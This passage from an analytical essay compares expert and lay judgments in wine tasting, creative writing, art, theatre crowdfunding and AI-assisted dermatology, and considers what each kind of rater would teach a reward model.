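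Some individual pairs were exceptions. Tasters strongly preferred a $26 California chardonnay to its $13 counterpart. But they also preferred the $56 Les Forts de Latour to the same estate's $200 Château Latour, the most expensive wine in the experiment. Goldstein and colleagues describe Weil's pairs as differing in price by an order of magnitude, which seems wrong for the reserve wines, since The Wine Gourd gives price ratios between 1.13 and 3.57.

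The even split in preferences is weaker evidence of a difference of taste than it appears, because many of the successful tasters must have guessed correctly by luck. Suppose 100 people try a reserve wine, 10 can tell it apart, and the other 90 guess. Thirty of the guessers would be right, bringing the total to the observed 40%. Those 30 perceived no difference, so their preferences would be random and should split about evenly. If six of the 10 who could tell the wine apart preferred the reserve, about 21 of the 40 successful tasters (52.5%) would prefer it, which an experiment with 13 to 56 successful tasters per pair could not distinguish from an even split. If all 10 preferred it, the figure would be 62.5%. Weil's results count against a strong shared preference for the reserve wines but are consistent with a mild one.

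These results are better evidence that most people noticed no difference. By this estimate, about nine in ten tasters could not detect a difference that the critic or winemaker considered important. This resembles a missed error, though nobody has shown that there was an error. Weil also gave one of the Bordeaux pairs to wine professionals, who were only slightly better than the amateurs at picking out the odd glass.

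In the third experiment in Weil's (2007) *Debunking Critics' Wine Words*, the tasters who found the odd glass tried to match the two wines to one critic's descriptions, which used different words for each. They succeeded 51% of the time, no better than chance. About half of all tasters found the odd glass, so the same arithmetic suggests that around half of the successful ones had really perceived a difference. If the descriptions had made sense to those people, about 75% of the matches should have been right, so even tasters who could tell the wines apart apparently got little from the critic's words.

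One gap in the design is that Weil asked people which wine they preferred but not which they thought was better. The Wine Gourd points out that the two can differ, as when someone who dislikes opera can still recognise a poor singer. An untrained drinker might correctly judge the reserve wine to be better and still prefer the other. In that case, lay and expert judges would agree more if asked about quality than if asked about enjoyment.

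### The same wine, judged again

The comparison so far has relied on the experts' verdicts without questioning them. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owned a winery in California, began to doubt such verdicts because wines like his own could win gold at one competition and do badly at others. Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards* reports that he persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's wine competition to let him study the judges' consistency.

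Hodgson's *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008) tested how consistently judges scored the same wine. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year from 2005 to 2008, in panels of four. Each panel received 30 wines in a sitting, three of them poured from the same bottle, so differences between bottles could not explain differences in those scores. About 10% of the judges kept their three scores within a single medal group, while another 10% at times scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than about the ones they liked. By Hodgson's analysis, only about half of the panels gave awards based on the wine alone.

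Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, tested whether wine judges were consistent enough to count as experts. He measured each judge's consistency with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large discrepancies more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no better than chance. Hodgson suggested 0.7 as the threshold for an expert, and fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies reached it. A different threshold would give a different percentage, but anyone who calls these judges experts because of their position has to account for how inconsistent many of them were.

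Later work by Jeffrey Bodington is more favorable to the judges. In *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017), he examined four tastings that included hidden repeats and found that judges gave the repeats closer ratings than chance would produce. About a third came within one rank of perfect consistency and two thirds within two ranks. In *Rate the Raters* (2020), he examined agreement between judges under ordinary competition conditions, using 54 judges and 2,811 wines. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with their colleagues' ratings, but about 10% of judges gave ratings indistinguishable from random scores.

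These findings are compatible with Hodgson's. A judge can rank wines roughly as everyone else does and still give the same wine different medals, because a small change in score near a boundary changes the medal. Averaging the scores of a four-person panel also cancels some of its members' inconsistency.

These results show that a professional title is a poor substitute for a repeat test, but not that trained judges are less consistent than ordinary drinkers. Hodgson tested only experts, and Goldstein's analysis did not include repeat tastings of the same wine, so neither study compares the two groups' consistency. Competition judges get little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, since a judge who gives the same wine both a gold and a bronze would normally never find out.

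Agreement between judges is separate from each judge's self-consistency. Robert Ashton's *Reliability and consensus of experienced wine judges* (2012) examines both and compares wine judges with other professions. Kopsacheilis, Analytis and colleagues (2024) use Ashton's comparison as a benchmark in *Crowdsourcing the assessment of wine quality*. By that benchmark, a correlation of 0.40 between two sources of wine ratings is well within the normal range for critics and comparable with the agreement among experts in clinical psychology. Wine experts may thus be less unusual than their reputation suggests, and an expert-lay correlation of 0.40 would not by itself show that lay judges fall outside the range of expert opinion.

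### Amateur ratings and critics' scores

The 0.40 figure is the average correlation that Kopsacheilis and colleagues found between amateurs and critics. They collected ratings of red Bordeaux from Vivino, an app where ordinary drinkers score wines, and matched them with scores from six individual critics and two publications. The matched data covered 371 wines from 41 châteaux, with a median of 73 amateur ratings per wine. They treated each wine's average Vivino rating as the score of one more critic.

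The critics agreed more with one another than with the amateurs. The correlations that Kopsacheilis and colleagues report for every pair of critics average about 0.57. Random error cannot easily explain the difference. An average of 73 ratings should contain less noise than one critic's score, so if noise were the only problem, critics' scores should correlate better with the Vivino average than with each other. But the critics tasted the wines from the barrel, when they were six to eight months old, so some of their agreement may come from tasting the wines in similar conditions.

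The experts also disagreed considerably with each other. The correlation between the critic Tim Atkin and the publication *Wine Advocate* was only 0.25, lower than either one's correlation with the amateurs on Vivino (0.41 and 0.50). The amateurs' correlation with *Decanter* was 0.16, so a comparison of Vivino with a single critic could have shown a wide or a narrow gap, depending on the critic chosen.

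Part of the gap seems to arise because the two groups are rating different things. Young red Bordeaux can be astringent, and many bottles improve for years. For all 13 vintages in the data, Vivino users gave higher ratings to wines they drank when older, which suggests that they were rating how much they enjoyed the wine at the time. Critics try to judge how a wine will turn out. Kopsacheilis and colleagues cite an analysis of critics' re-tastings in which the average revision was zero or slightly negative, which is consistent with the first scores having already allowed for ageing. According to the summary of Weil's *Analysis of Reserve and Regular Bottlings* (2005), drinkers' preference for reserve wines also grew as those wines aged. Some of the Vivino pattern could instead reflect who opens old bottles, since people who keep a wine for 12 years are likely to be enthusiasts.

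The advice that follows is to trust critics when buying a wine to lay down and the app when choosing one for tonight.

Kopsacheilis and colleagues also compared the ratings with the weather, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Warm growing seasons generally help grapes in Bordeaux, while rain in August can rot them. Both groups' ratings followed this pattern. Near the average temperature, each extra degree Celsius between April and August was associated with an increase of 0.63 standard deviations in amateurs' ratings and 0.83 in critics' ratings. Both groups gave lower ratings after a wet August or a hot September. Their model accounted for 40% of the variation in amateurs' ratings within each château and 63% of the variation in critics' ratings.

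This is about as close to an independent check as wine research gets, but it is only a partial one. Weather affects the grapes but doesn't measure how good the wine is. There were also only 13 vintages, and every wine from a given year had the same weather. The critics' closer fit could mean that they perceive more, that their tastes are more alike, as Kopsacheilis and colleagues suggest, or that they had heard what the summer was like. A critic who marks down wines from a year known to be wet would appear sensitive to the weather even without tasting its effects.

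Vivino users usually know what they are drinking and can often see its price, so their scores are not a substitute for blind ratings. *Factors influencing wine ratings in an online wine community* (2024) describes earlier research by Oczkowski and Pawsey, who found a gap between consumer and expert ratings and attributed it to different sensory preferences. They also found that consumer ratings were correlated with price. Untrained tasters in Goldstein's blind tastings did not prefer expensive wine, which suggests that some of the apparent agreement online comes from the label.

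Lay scores can also drift. *In Vi(vi)no Veritas?* (Janßen and Ribar, 2023) examined more than 5 million reviews on an online wine platform from 2014 to 2020. The numerical scores rose strongly, but the sentiment of the written reviews did not, and the discrepancy appeared to be larger among less experienced reviewers. Comparing recent amateur scores with older expert ones would therefore exaggerate a gap where amateurs rate the wine higher and conceal one where they rate it lower, even if nobody's opinion of the wine had changed.

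### The key in the cask

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two wine tasters' verdicts were checked. Sancho Panza boasts that judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a large cask of wine that was supposed to be excellent. The first found it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the second found it good apart from a taste of iron. Everybody laughed at them until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

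The two experts disagreed with each other as well as with the crowd, and both were right. A measure of consensus would have counted against them, and a majority vote would have dismissed them. They could be proved right because each had made a specific claim about what was in the cask. If they had said only that the wine was a little disappointing, finding the key would have been much weaker evidence for their judgment.

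Even so, the key in the cask shows only that the kinsmen could taste something the others missed, not that the others were wrong to enjoy the wine. Hume himself held that beauty and deformity belong to the feelings of the person judging, though he thought certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to produce those feelings. If the object in the cask had been poisonous, the drinkers' enjoyment would have been irrelevant, because they would have cared about the poison had they known of it.

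Hume also considered the case where nobody can empty the cask. The kinsmen's palates would have been just as delicate, he wrote, but the bystanders would have been harder to convince. His remedy was to show a doubter the disputed quality on its own and in a strong form, get him to agree that it pleases or offends, and then show him that the same quality is present, more faintly, in the case at hand. A doubter who still can't perceive it must conclude that his own taste is to blame. This is a more demanding version of explaining a fault to lay judges and asking them to choose again, because the doubter first has to recognise the fault without relying on the expert's word.

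Suggestion can spoil this kind of demonstration. In a beer experiment that Goldstein and colleagues describe, one group learned that their beer contained vinegar before drinking it, and another learned after drinking it but before rating it. The first group rated the beer significantly lower. Knowing about the vinegar beforehand seems to have changed how the beer tasted. Similarly, when a judge turns against an output after hearing about its flaw, that flaw may not have mattered to them before.

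### What a different response to price can mean

Price cannot replace an answer key, because it reflects scarcity and reputation as well as what is in the bottle. Goldstein and colleagues cite evidence that Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux wines, so critics help set the prices that studies then use to test expert taste. When trained tasters rate expensive wines higher, they may be detecting quality, or they may have learned to enjoy styles that other experts made expensive. Kopsacheilis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between price and rated quality was only 0.30.

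Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether trained tasters have acquired a taste or had keener senses to begin with, which might have drawn them to wine courses. Hume would also have expected practice to sharpen perception. A study could separate these explanations by having the same people rate wines blind and try to pick the odd glass out of three, both before and after a course. Getting better at finding the odd glass would mean the course had sharpened their perception, while a change only in their preferences would mean it had taught them what to like. Passing the test easily before the course would point to natural ability. Professionals barely outdid amateurs on Weil's single pair of Bordeaux wines, which hints that perception is only part of the explanation, but one pair is weak evidence.

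Goldstein and colleagues conclude that people without training should not expect to enjoy a wine more because it is expensive or because experts appreciate it. The claim about price follows directly from their data, but the claim about experts is less secure because they never tested whether a trained taster's rating of a particular wine predicts an untrained taster's rating of the same wine. The Vivino results suggest that critics' scores carry some information about what amateurs will enjoy, at least among people who drink red Bordeaux, although some of that correlation could come from amateurs who had read the critics first.

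## Art and writing: blind ratings by trained and untrained audiences

Ratings of writing are more like the labels used to train a language model than ratings of wine are, because a language model's output is text. Unlike the drinkers around Hume's cask, who could not see what was inside it, trained and untrained readers can both see the whole text, although trained readers may notice more of it.

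### Imitations of well-known authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared expert and lay judges directly. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each passage, the writers had 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of the intended content. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same instructions.

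Judges then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. In some comparisons, they chose the better-written passage. In others, they also read a passage by the original author and chose which of the two was closer to that author's style. The expert judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The lay judges were 516 college-educated people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Three experts and about 20 lay judges compared each pair on each question, so experts supplied only 1,440 of the 10,920 judgments.

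Carelessness probably doesn't explain the lay judges' choices. The judges had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their reasons.

### Reading the odds ratios

The results are odds ratios that compare the AI passages with the human ones, not one group of judges with the other. Judges favoured the AI passages if the ratio is above 1 and the human passages if it is below 1. For example, if the AI passages won 75% of comparisons, their odds would be 3 and the human passages' odds would be 1/3, so the odds ratio would be 9.

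Odds ratios look more dramatic than win rates. In a choice between two passages, every win for one is a loss for the other, and the ratio counts it on both sides. If the AI passages win a share p of the comparisons:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The experts' odds ratio for the quality of the prompted AI text was 0.13, which corresponds to a win rate of about 27%. The experts therefore chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe preferences of this size as six- to eight-fold. The table gives both odds ratios and win rates. The win rates for prompted text come from the formula, which also reproduces the win rates they report for fine-tuned text, to within rounding.

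| AI text | Question | Experts: odds ratio (AI win rate) | Lay judges: odds ratio (AI win rate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted | Style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned | Style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

With prompted text, experts strongly preferred the human writers on quality, while lay judges had a modest but clear preference for AI (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.53 to 2.15). On style, experts again strongly favoured the human writers, while lay judges had no significant preference.

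For the second half of the study, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages the writers had imitated. Both groups now preferred the AI text on both questions, the lay judges by a wider margin. The result on quality is less certain for the experts, whose confidence interval ran from 1.16 to 3.02. It also depends on only 30 AI passages, one per author, each compared with three human ones.

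### Agreement within each group

The experts agreed with one another much more than the lay judges did. On the quality of prompted passages, Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among lay judges. At 0.08, two lay judges comparing the same pair would choose the same winner about 55% of the time.

It is roughly right to call any single lay label mostly noise. But noise alone can't produce a preference for AI, and combining the labels of a large panel offsets much of it. If we treat kappa as a rough measure of one judge's reliability, the formula for panels gives a combined reliability of about 0.62 for the 19 lay judges and 0.68 for the three experts. The two panels reached opposite verdicts even though they were about equally reliable.

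After fine-tuning, kappa for quality rose to 0.67 among the experts but only to 0.12 among the lay judges. The AI passages won 58% of the experts' comparisons, and a kappa this high means the experts mostly agreed on which AI passages were better than the competing passages and which were worse, rather than being evenly divided over each pair.

### The part played by clichés

Chakrabarty and colleagues suspected that the experts were reacting to the habits of AI prose, so they ran every passage through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Among experts judging the style of prompted text, a one-unit rise in Pangram's score cut the odds of choosing a passage by a factor of 6.3, while lay judges showed no aversion to passages with higher scores.

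The detector results confirm that experts disliked the AI text but don't identify what they disliked. With prompted text, the detector separated AI from human passages almost perfectly, so its score was nearly equivalent to a label for who had written the passage. The factor of 6.3 is almost exactly the inverse of the experts' odds ratio for style (1/0.16 is 6.25).

Among experts, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and their choices, and the three stylistic features tested, including clichés, together accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés fell to 1.3%, which was not statistically significant. Clichés were thus part of what separated the groups, but about three-quarters of the link among experts came from something other than the three features. The analysis also relies on correlations, so some of the effect attributed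 to clichés may come from other weaknesses in the same passages, such as a predictable ending.

### Why the gap narrowed

Fine-tuning reduced the difference between experts' and lay judges' win rates on quality from about 30 points to 12. Lay judges' preference for AI also grew, from 57% to 70%, so fine-tuning must have given the passages something that people without training could appreciate, besides removing any flaw that only experts noticed.

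The first half of the study used three models and 50 authors and the second used one model and 30 authors, but these differences don't easily explain that rise. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' author-by-author comparison, fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate on quality for 24 of the 30, with a median gain of 13.4 points. Those figures pool both groups of readers, so they mostly reflect lay judgments.

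Better imitation is a likely source of the improvement. Experts preferred the AI's writing on style in 29% of comparisons before fine-tuning and 74% after, and a model that has learned a prize-winning novelist's habits may write better as well as more like that novelist. Most plausibly, fine-tuning both removed the signs of AI prose that bothered experts and produced prose that pleased everyone.

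An experiment could test whether the improvement came from removing clichés or from the imitation. Editors could replace only the clichés in the prompted passages, and new panels of experts and lay readers could judge the results. If only the experts liked the passages more after the edits, that would point to the removal of clichés. If neither group's preference changed much, the clichés had mattered little, and the improvement came from the imitation.

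The experts in this study were also judging their peers, who may have learned similar ideas of good prose in similar programmes. This could have inflated the experts' preference for the human passages in the first half. But it evidently wasn't the only influence on their judgments, since they later preferred the fine-tuned AI's passages to those by the same peers.

### Poems that lay readers preferred

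Lay readers' liking for AI writing extends to poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced, without selecting for quality. When 1,634 people tried to tell the AI poems from the human ones, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

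Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five human and five AI, on scales from 1 to 7. The AI poems averaged about one point higher for overall quality, and every AI poem scored above every human one. Porter and Machery think that people liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. When participants in the first experiment explained their guesses, they said 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, and 29 times that an AI poem didn't. Many apparently expected to like human poetry more, so they assumed that the poems they enjoyed were by humans.

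The study tested no experts, and about 90% of participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that difficult poems reward close study, which implies that practised readers would rank them higher. They did not test this, so their account of a gap between experts and lay people is only suggestive. Participants with more experience of poetry were no better at spotting the AI poems, though few had much experience.

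One of their results complicates the study of novelists' styles. Some participants were told that AI had written all the poems and others that a human had, regardless of who actually wrote them. The first group rated the poems about 0.8 points lower. Chakrabarty's experts saw no labels, but they may have recognised the prompted AI prose and marked it down because AI wrote it. If so, fine-tuning narrowed the gap partly by making the AI prose harder to recognise.

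In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Davis (2024) disputes the claim that AI and human poems are indistinguishable. He read the whole collection and found almost no original thoughts, metaphors or phrases in the AI poems. He excluded one supposed imitation of Chaucer because it was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49 AI poems, 42 used four-line stanzas, and all but two kept to a simple alternation of stressed and unstressed syllables.

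From this he derived a rule that a poem is by ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule classifies about 88% of the poems correctly, and most of the human poems it misclassifies are Shakespeare's sonnets. The differences were therefore visible, but participants didn't know which ones mattered. Davis expects that anyone shown five examples of each kind would score very high. *What genre of writing is AI generated poetry* (2024), a blog post, describes getting every poem right, with little effort, in a quiz drawn from the same collection.

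Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation of the preference itself. He thinks it is close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than the AI version, but says it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the cheerful, shallow one. He also blames the choice of poets, most of whom weren't writing for a mass audience. Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost might have done better. Davis knew which poems were AI-generated when he judged them, so his low opinion of the AI poems is not a blind expert rating, but his counts of stanzas and rhymes don't depend on his taste.

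In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without the authors' names. Some praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, and the students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height. George Orwell concluded that many self-described lovers of poetry could not tell a good poem from a bad one. But the students' judgments were measured only against the opinions of critics, who knew the authors' names.

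### Published poets and students

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), 205 college students had ten minutes to write a science-fiction haiku. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. The judges had no scoring guide and did not confer.

The correlation between the poets' and the students' average ratings was 0.216, so the students' ranking of the poems would reveal very little about the poets' ranking. Random error does not explain the low correlation, because the poets' panel had a reliability of 0.832 and the students' panel 0.935. Correcting for noise with Spearman's formula raises the correlation only to about 0.25.

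The students' ratings were highly reliable because the panel was large. With panels of ten, reliability would have been 0.575 for the students, compared with about 0.80 for the poets, so individual poets agreed with one another much more than individual students did. Still, the large student panel consistently ranked the poems by a different standard from the poets'. A researcher who checked only whether the students agreed would have rated the panel excellent and missed this difference.

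The poets were also harsher, with an average rating of 3.09 against the students' 4.47. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the poets have higher standards because they usually read much better poems. The difference is hard to interpret, because both groups were instructed to spread the poems roughly evenly over the six levels, which should have given each an average near 3.5. The students' numbers probably contain an error, since their average for one poem is 6.88, above the top of the scale. An error that shifted all their ratings equally would not affect the correlation, but a less regular one could.

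Kaufman and colleagues compare the students' ratings to the People's Choice Awards, which are a better guide than the Academy Awards to what audiences enjoy. They also doubt that prominent poets are the right experts for beginners' work, and suggest that teachers of creative writing might judge it better. The kind of expertise matters in art too. In an earlier study they describe, artists, art teachers and psychologists rated collages by 22 girls aged 7 to 11. The artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with the art teachers' ratings and at 0.44 with the psychologists'.

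The technique used in this research treats experts in a field as the final judges of creativity in it, so the poets were right by definition. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that experts can agree while using inappropriate standards or sharing a bias. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, review later work and conclude that novices may be poor judges of creativity, while people with some experience may be a workable compromise. The size of the gap also depends on the form of writing. Expert and novice ratings of student short stories correlated at 0.71, so the result for ten-minute haiku does not necessarily apply to all creative writing.

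### What trained viewers value in paintings

Research on paintings more clearly separates what people see in a work from how they value it. Hekkert and Van Wieringen (1996), in *Beauty in the Eye of Expert and Nonexpert Beholders*, showed sets of 10 to 20 slides of young artists' work to art professionals and to people with an active interest in art but no professional expertise. The two groups rated each work's originality, craftsmanship and quality, and their ratings agreed significantly only on originality.

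Ratings of originality and quality were also more strongly correlated among experts (0.88) than among non-experts (0.40). Hekkert and Van Wieringen conclude that experts value originality much more. On this reading, both groups saw roughly the same originality and disagreed about how much it should count, which is a difference of taste. However, the correlation among experts could also be high because experts who admire a painting then call it original.

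Individual experts agreed little with one another (intraclass correlations between 0.17 and 0.22). Non-experts agreed even less when rating craftsmanship (0.08), so noise might be hiding some agreement between the groups.

Discussion does not reliably solve this problem. In *Assessment of aesthetic quality of artworks by expert observers*, Hekkert and van Wieringen compared the average of four to six experts' separate ratings with the verdict they reached together after discussion. The group's verdict often reflected just one member's initial opinion. A developer who brings experts together to agree on labels could end up with the most persuasive expert's opinion.

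Experiments, unlike rating studies, can show which features of a painting cause a disagreement. Hekkert and van Wieringen (1996), in *The Impact of Level of Expertise*, altered 12 post-impressionist paintings to make them abstract, black-and-white or both, which gave 48 pictures including the originals. Three groups of 20 people, with different levels of expertise in art, rated them. People liked the altered versions less, but the drop was smaller in groups with more expertise. Because the pictures were otherwise the same, the result links the gap between groups to realism and colour.

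Bimler, Snellock and Paramei (2019) found a similar pattern with unaltered paintings. They asked 30 art students and 33 psychology students to rate 24 works from 1900 to 1935, half of them abstract. The art students found the abstract works more interesting, beautiful, informative and sophisticated than the psychology students did. As with wine, neither study can show whether training changed people's preferences or attracted people who already had those preferences.

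### Images made by AI

There is less evidence on how experts and lay people rate AI images than on how they rate prose. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, published in January 2025, people saw 50 pairs of unlabelled artworks and preferred the AI one significantly more often than the human one, with a moderate effect size. They did so even though a separate group could pick out the AI works better than chance. The study did not compare artists with lay viewers.

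Other research points the opposite way. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports one experiment in which 250 people rated works on a scale and another in which 102 people chose between two works. The results conflicted, and in the direct choices people tended to prefer human art. Since this study and the one discussed above both used direct choices but reached opposite conclusions, the selection of images probably matters a great deal. Someone who picks striking AI images and dull paintings can unintentionally produce a preference for AI.

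Art education seems to affect whether people can tell AI paintings from human ones. *Judging AI-generated paintings* (October 2026) found significant differences between groups with different art-education backgrounds. But people can recognise an AI painting without disliking it. In September 2026, *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* still described the effect of professional training on people's responses as an open question and set out to study it with eye-tracking and recordings of brain activity. It is unclear whether the reversal that Chakrabarty and colleagues found in prose also occurs with images.

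### Theatre audiences with money to spend

Crowds and experts can agree about the arts. In *Wisdom or Madness?*, Mollick and Nanda (2016) compared the public's funding decisions on theatre proposals from the largest crowdfunding website with the judgments of a panel of national experts. They chose theatre because they thought crowds and experts might differ greatly there, but they found significant agreement. Where the two disagreed, the crowd was usually willing to fund a project that the experts might have turned down.

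Mollick and Nanda then compared the outcomes of projects that only the crowd had selected with those of projects that both groups had selected, and found no quantitative or qualitative differences. If the experts had seen faults that the crowd missed, the projects they would have rejected should have turned out worse. Mollick and Nanda conclude that crowds can rescue good projects that experts would pass over.

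This study is the strongest evidence in the arts against treating disagreement with experts as a sign of lay error, because it is the only comparison here that checks judgments against later outcomes. But it covers only one direction of disagreement. Projects that experts liked but the crowd refused to fund left no comparable record, so the study can't show whether the crowd was wrong to refuse them. The finding of no difference also depends on measuring the right outcomes, since a theatre company can deliver everything it promised and still stage a dull production.

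People who back a play spend their own money on something they hope to enjoy, so they have a stake in the result that a crowd worker paid $15 an hour to compare two paragraphs does not. Many backers also know the theatre well, so they may be closer to experienced amateurs than to the students who rated haiku. This could explain some of the agreement.

### What a reward model would learn

Blind ratings can show whether a reward signal depends on who supplies it. Converted to Bradley-Terry scores, Chakrabarty's quality ratings imply that a reward model trained on the lay labels would score prompted AI prose about 0.30 above the human prose, while one trained on the expert labels would score it about 1.02 below. Experts rejected the AI prose in nearly three of every four comparisons, but lay judges supplied 2,850 of the 3,300 labels, so the AI prose wins about 53% of the pooled comparisons.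 Training on the pooled labels would therefore slightly encourage the AI prose.

The fine-tuned prose would score 0.85 above the human passages with lay labels and 0.31 above with expert ones, so the choice of judges affects only the strength of the preference. A developer with a limited budget for experts should therefore spend it on the kinds of output where the two groups' preferences point in opposite directions. Rating each quality separately, or comparing versions that differ in one feature, can then help show what drives the disagreement.

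No number of blind ratings can establish that the lay labels are mistaken. The lay judges may have preferred the prompted AI prose because they missed the clichés, or they may have noticed them and not minded. The experts may also have marked the text down because it sounded like AI. A developer of light fiction for the general public may want to reward the lay preference, but the same labels would train an editing tool for novelists badly, because its users are experts.

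A narrower gap between expert and lay judges is just as ambiguous. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap, but it may have done so by improving the prose or by removing the signs that had made experts suspicious. The difference matters little in fiction, which is written mostly for the reader's experience. In legal or medical answers, removing the warning signs but leaving the errors would shrink the gap while making the answers more dangerous.

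## Medical explanations: judgments that can be checked

Medicine, unlike wine or fiction, has a way to find out who was right. A biopsy shows whether a mole was cancerous, independently of what experts or lay judges thought of the photograph. Many medical studies rely on weaker checks, such as a doctor's grading of an answer or a hospital's record of the treatment it chose. These are themselves expert opinions, so they are poor evidence of whether the experts were wrong.

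### Persuasive explanations of skin photographs

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how much an AI model's explanations influence people with and without medical training. They showed 623 lay people photographs of skin marks and asked whether each was a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, both with and without the model's help. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two.

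Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. One randomly assigned group saw nothing more. The other groups also saw a heat map of the regions behind the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table gives the percentage-point change in lay accuracy with each kind of help.

| Help | Model right | Model wrong | All 12 photographs |
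| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped lay people overall only because the model was usually right. Ten gains of 13.4 points and two losses of 21.1 average to a gain of 7.7. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, a model that was right less than about 61% of the time would leave lay people worse off than if they had no help.

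The average improvement also came mostly from ordinary moles. Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, with a gain of about 11 points on ordinary moles but only about 1 point on melanomas, where a mistake is more dangerous.

Wrong explanations changed lay people's accuracy more than right ones did (21.1 points against 13.4), but lay people started with about 70% of their answers right, so they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If they started at 70% on both kinds of photograph, the written explanation moved a net 45% of those who had disagreed with the model to its answer when it was right (13.4 of 30 points), and 30% when it was wrong (21.1 of 70). The prediction alone moved 29% when it was right and 21% when it was wrong. On this estimate, lay people resisted wrong advice a little better than right advice, but adding a written explanation made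 both kinds about one and a half times as persuasive.

A developer who trained a model on lay approval would probably reward it simply for including an explanation, nearly as much when the diagnosis was wrong as when it was right. The additional harm from written explanations, compared with the prediction alone, is only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

The explanations rarely described features that weren't in the photograph. More often they applied the textbook signs of melanoma to marks that showed those signs only faintly or in part. In one case the model mistook a dysplastic nevus, an odd-looking but benign mole, for a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves had different shapes. A lay judge could look at the photograph, agree about the shape, and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. The error was in inferring melanoma from the uneven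 shape, and to spot it a judge would need to know how lopsided a harmless mole can be.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, so expert and lay opinion can be compared more directly. When the model was right, lay people trusted the written explanations more than the heat maps or similar photographs, and this preference was more noticeable where the dermatologists had rated the explanations poor. Zewe also reports, in an MIT News article on the study titled *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The dermatologists agreed with one another only moderately (Fleiss' kappas of 0.42 and 0.37), so the distinction between good and poor explanations is uncertain.

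GPT-4V dates from 2023, and Xu and colleagues concede that their instructions to it may have encouraged a confident tone. Newer models might give more cautious explanations, but they still misdiagnose skin cancer. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 images of 200 lesions with biopsy results. The models chose among six diagnoses and got 84 and 85 lesions right, or about 42%. Lynch, a dermatologist, had also taken an image-recognition network from 2015 and trained it further on skin images, and it got 125 right. These were hard cases, since even the benign lesions had worried a clinician enough to take a biopsy. Both language models labelled one melanoma a harmless growth and wrote that the patient could be discharged.

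### Physicians on a harder task

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, and the model's wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. Comparing this with the lay results doesn't show that expertise protects people from bad advice, because the physicians did a different task. Lay participants chose between two answers, while physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each case, with the help of a list of 445 skin diseases. Without the model, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time.

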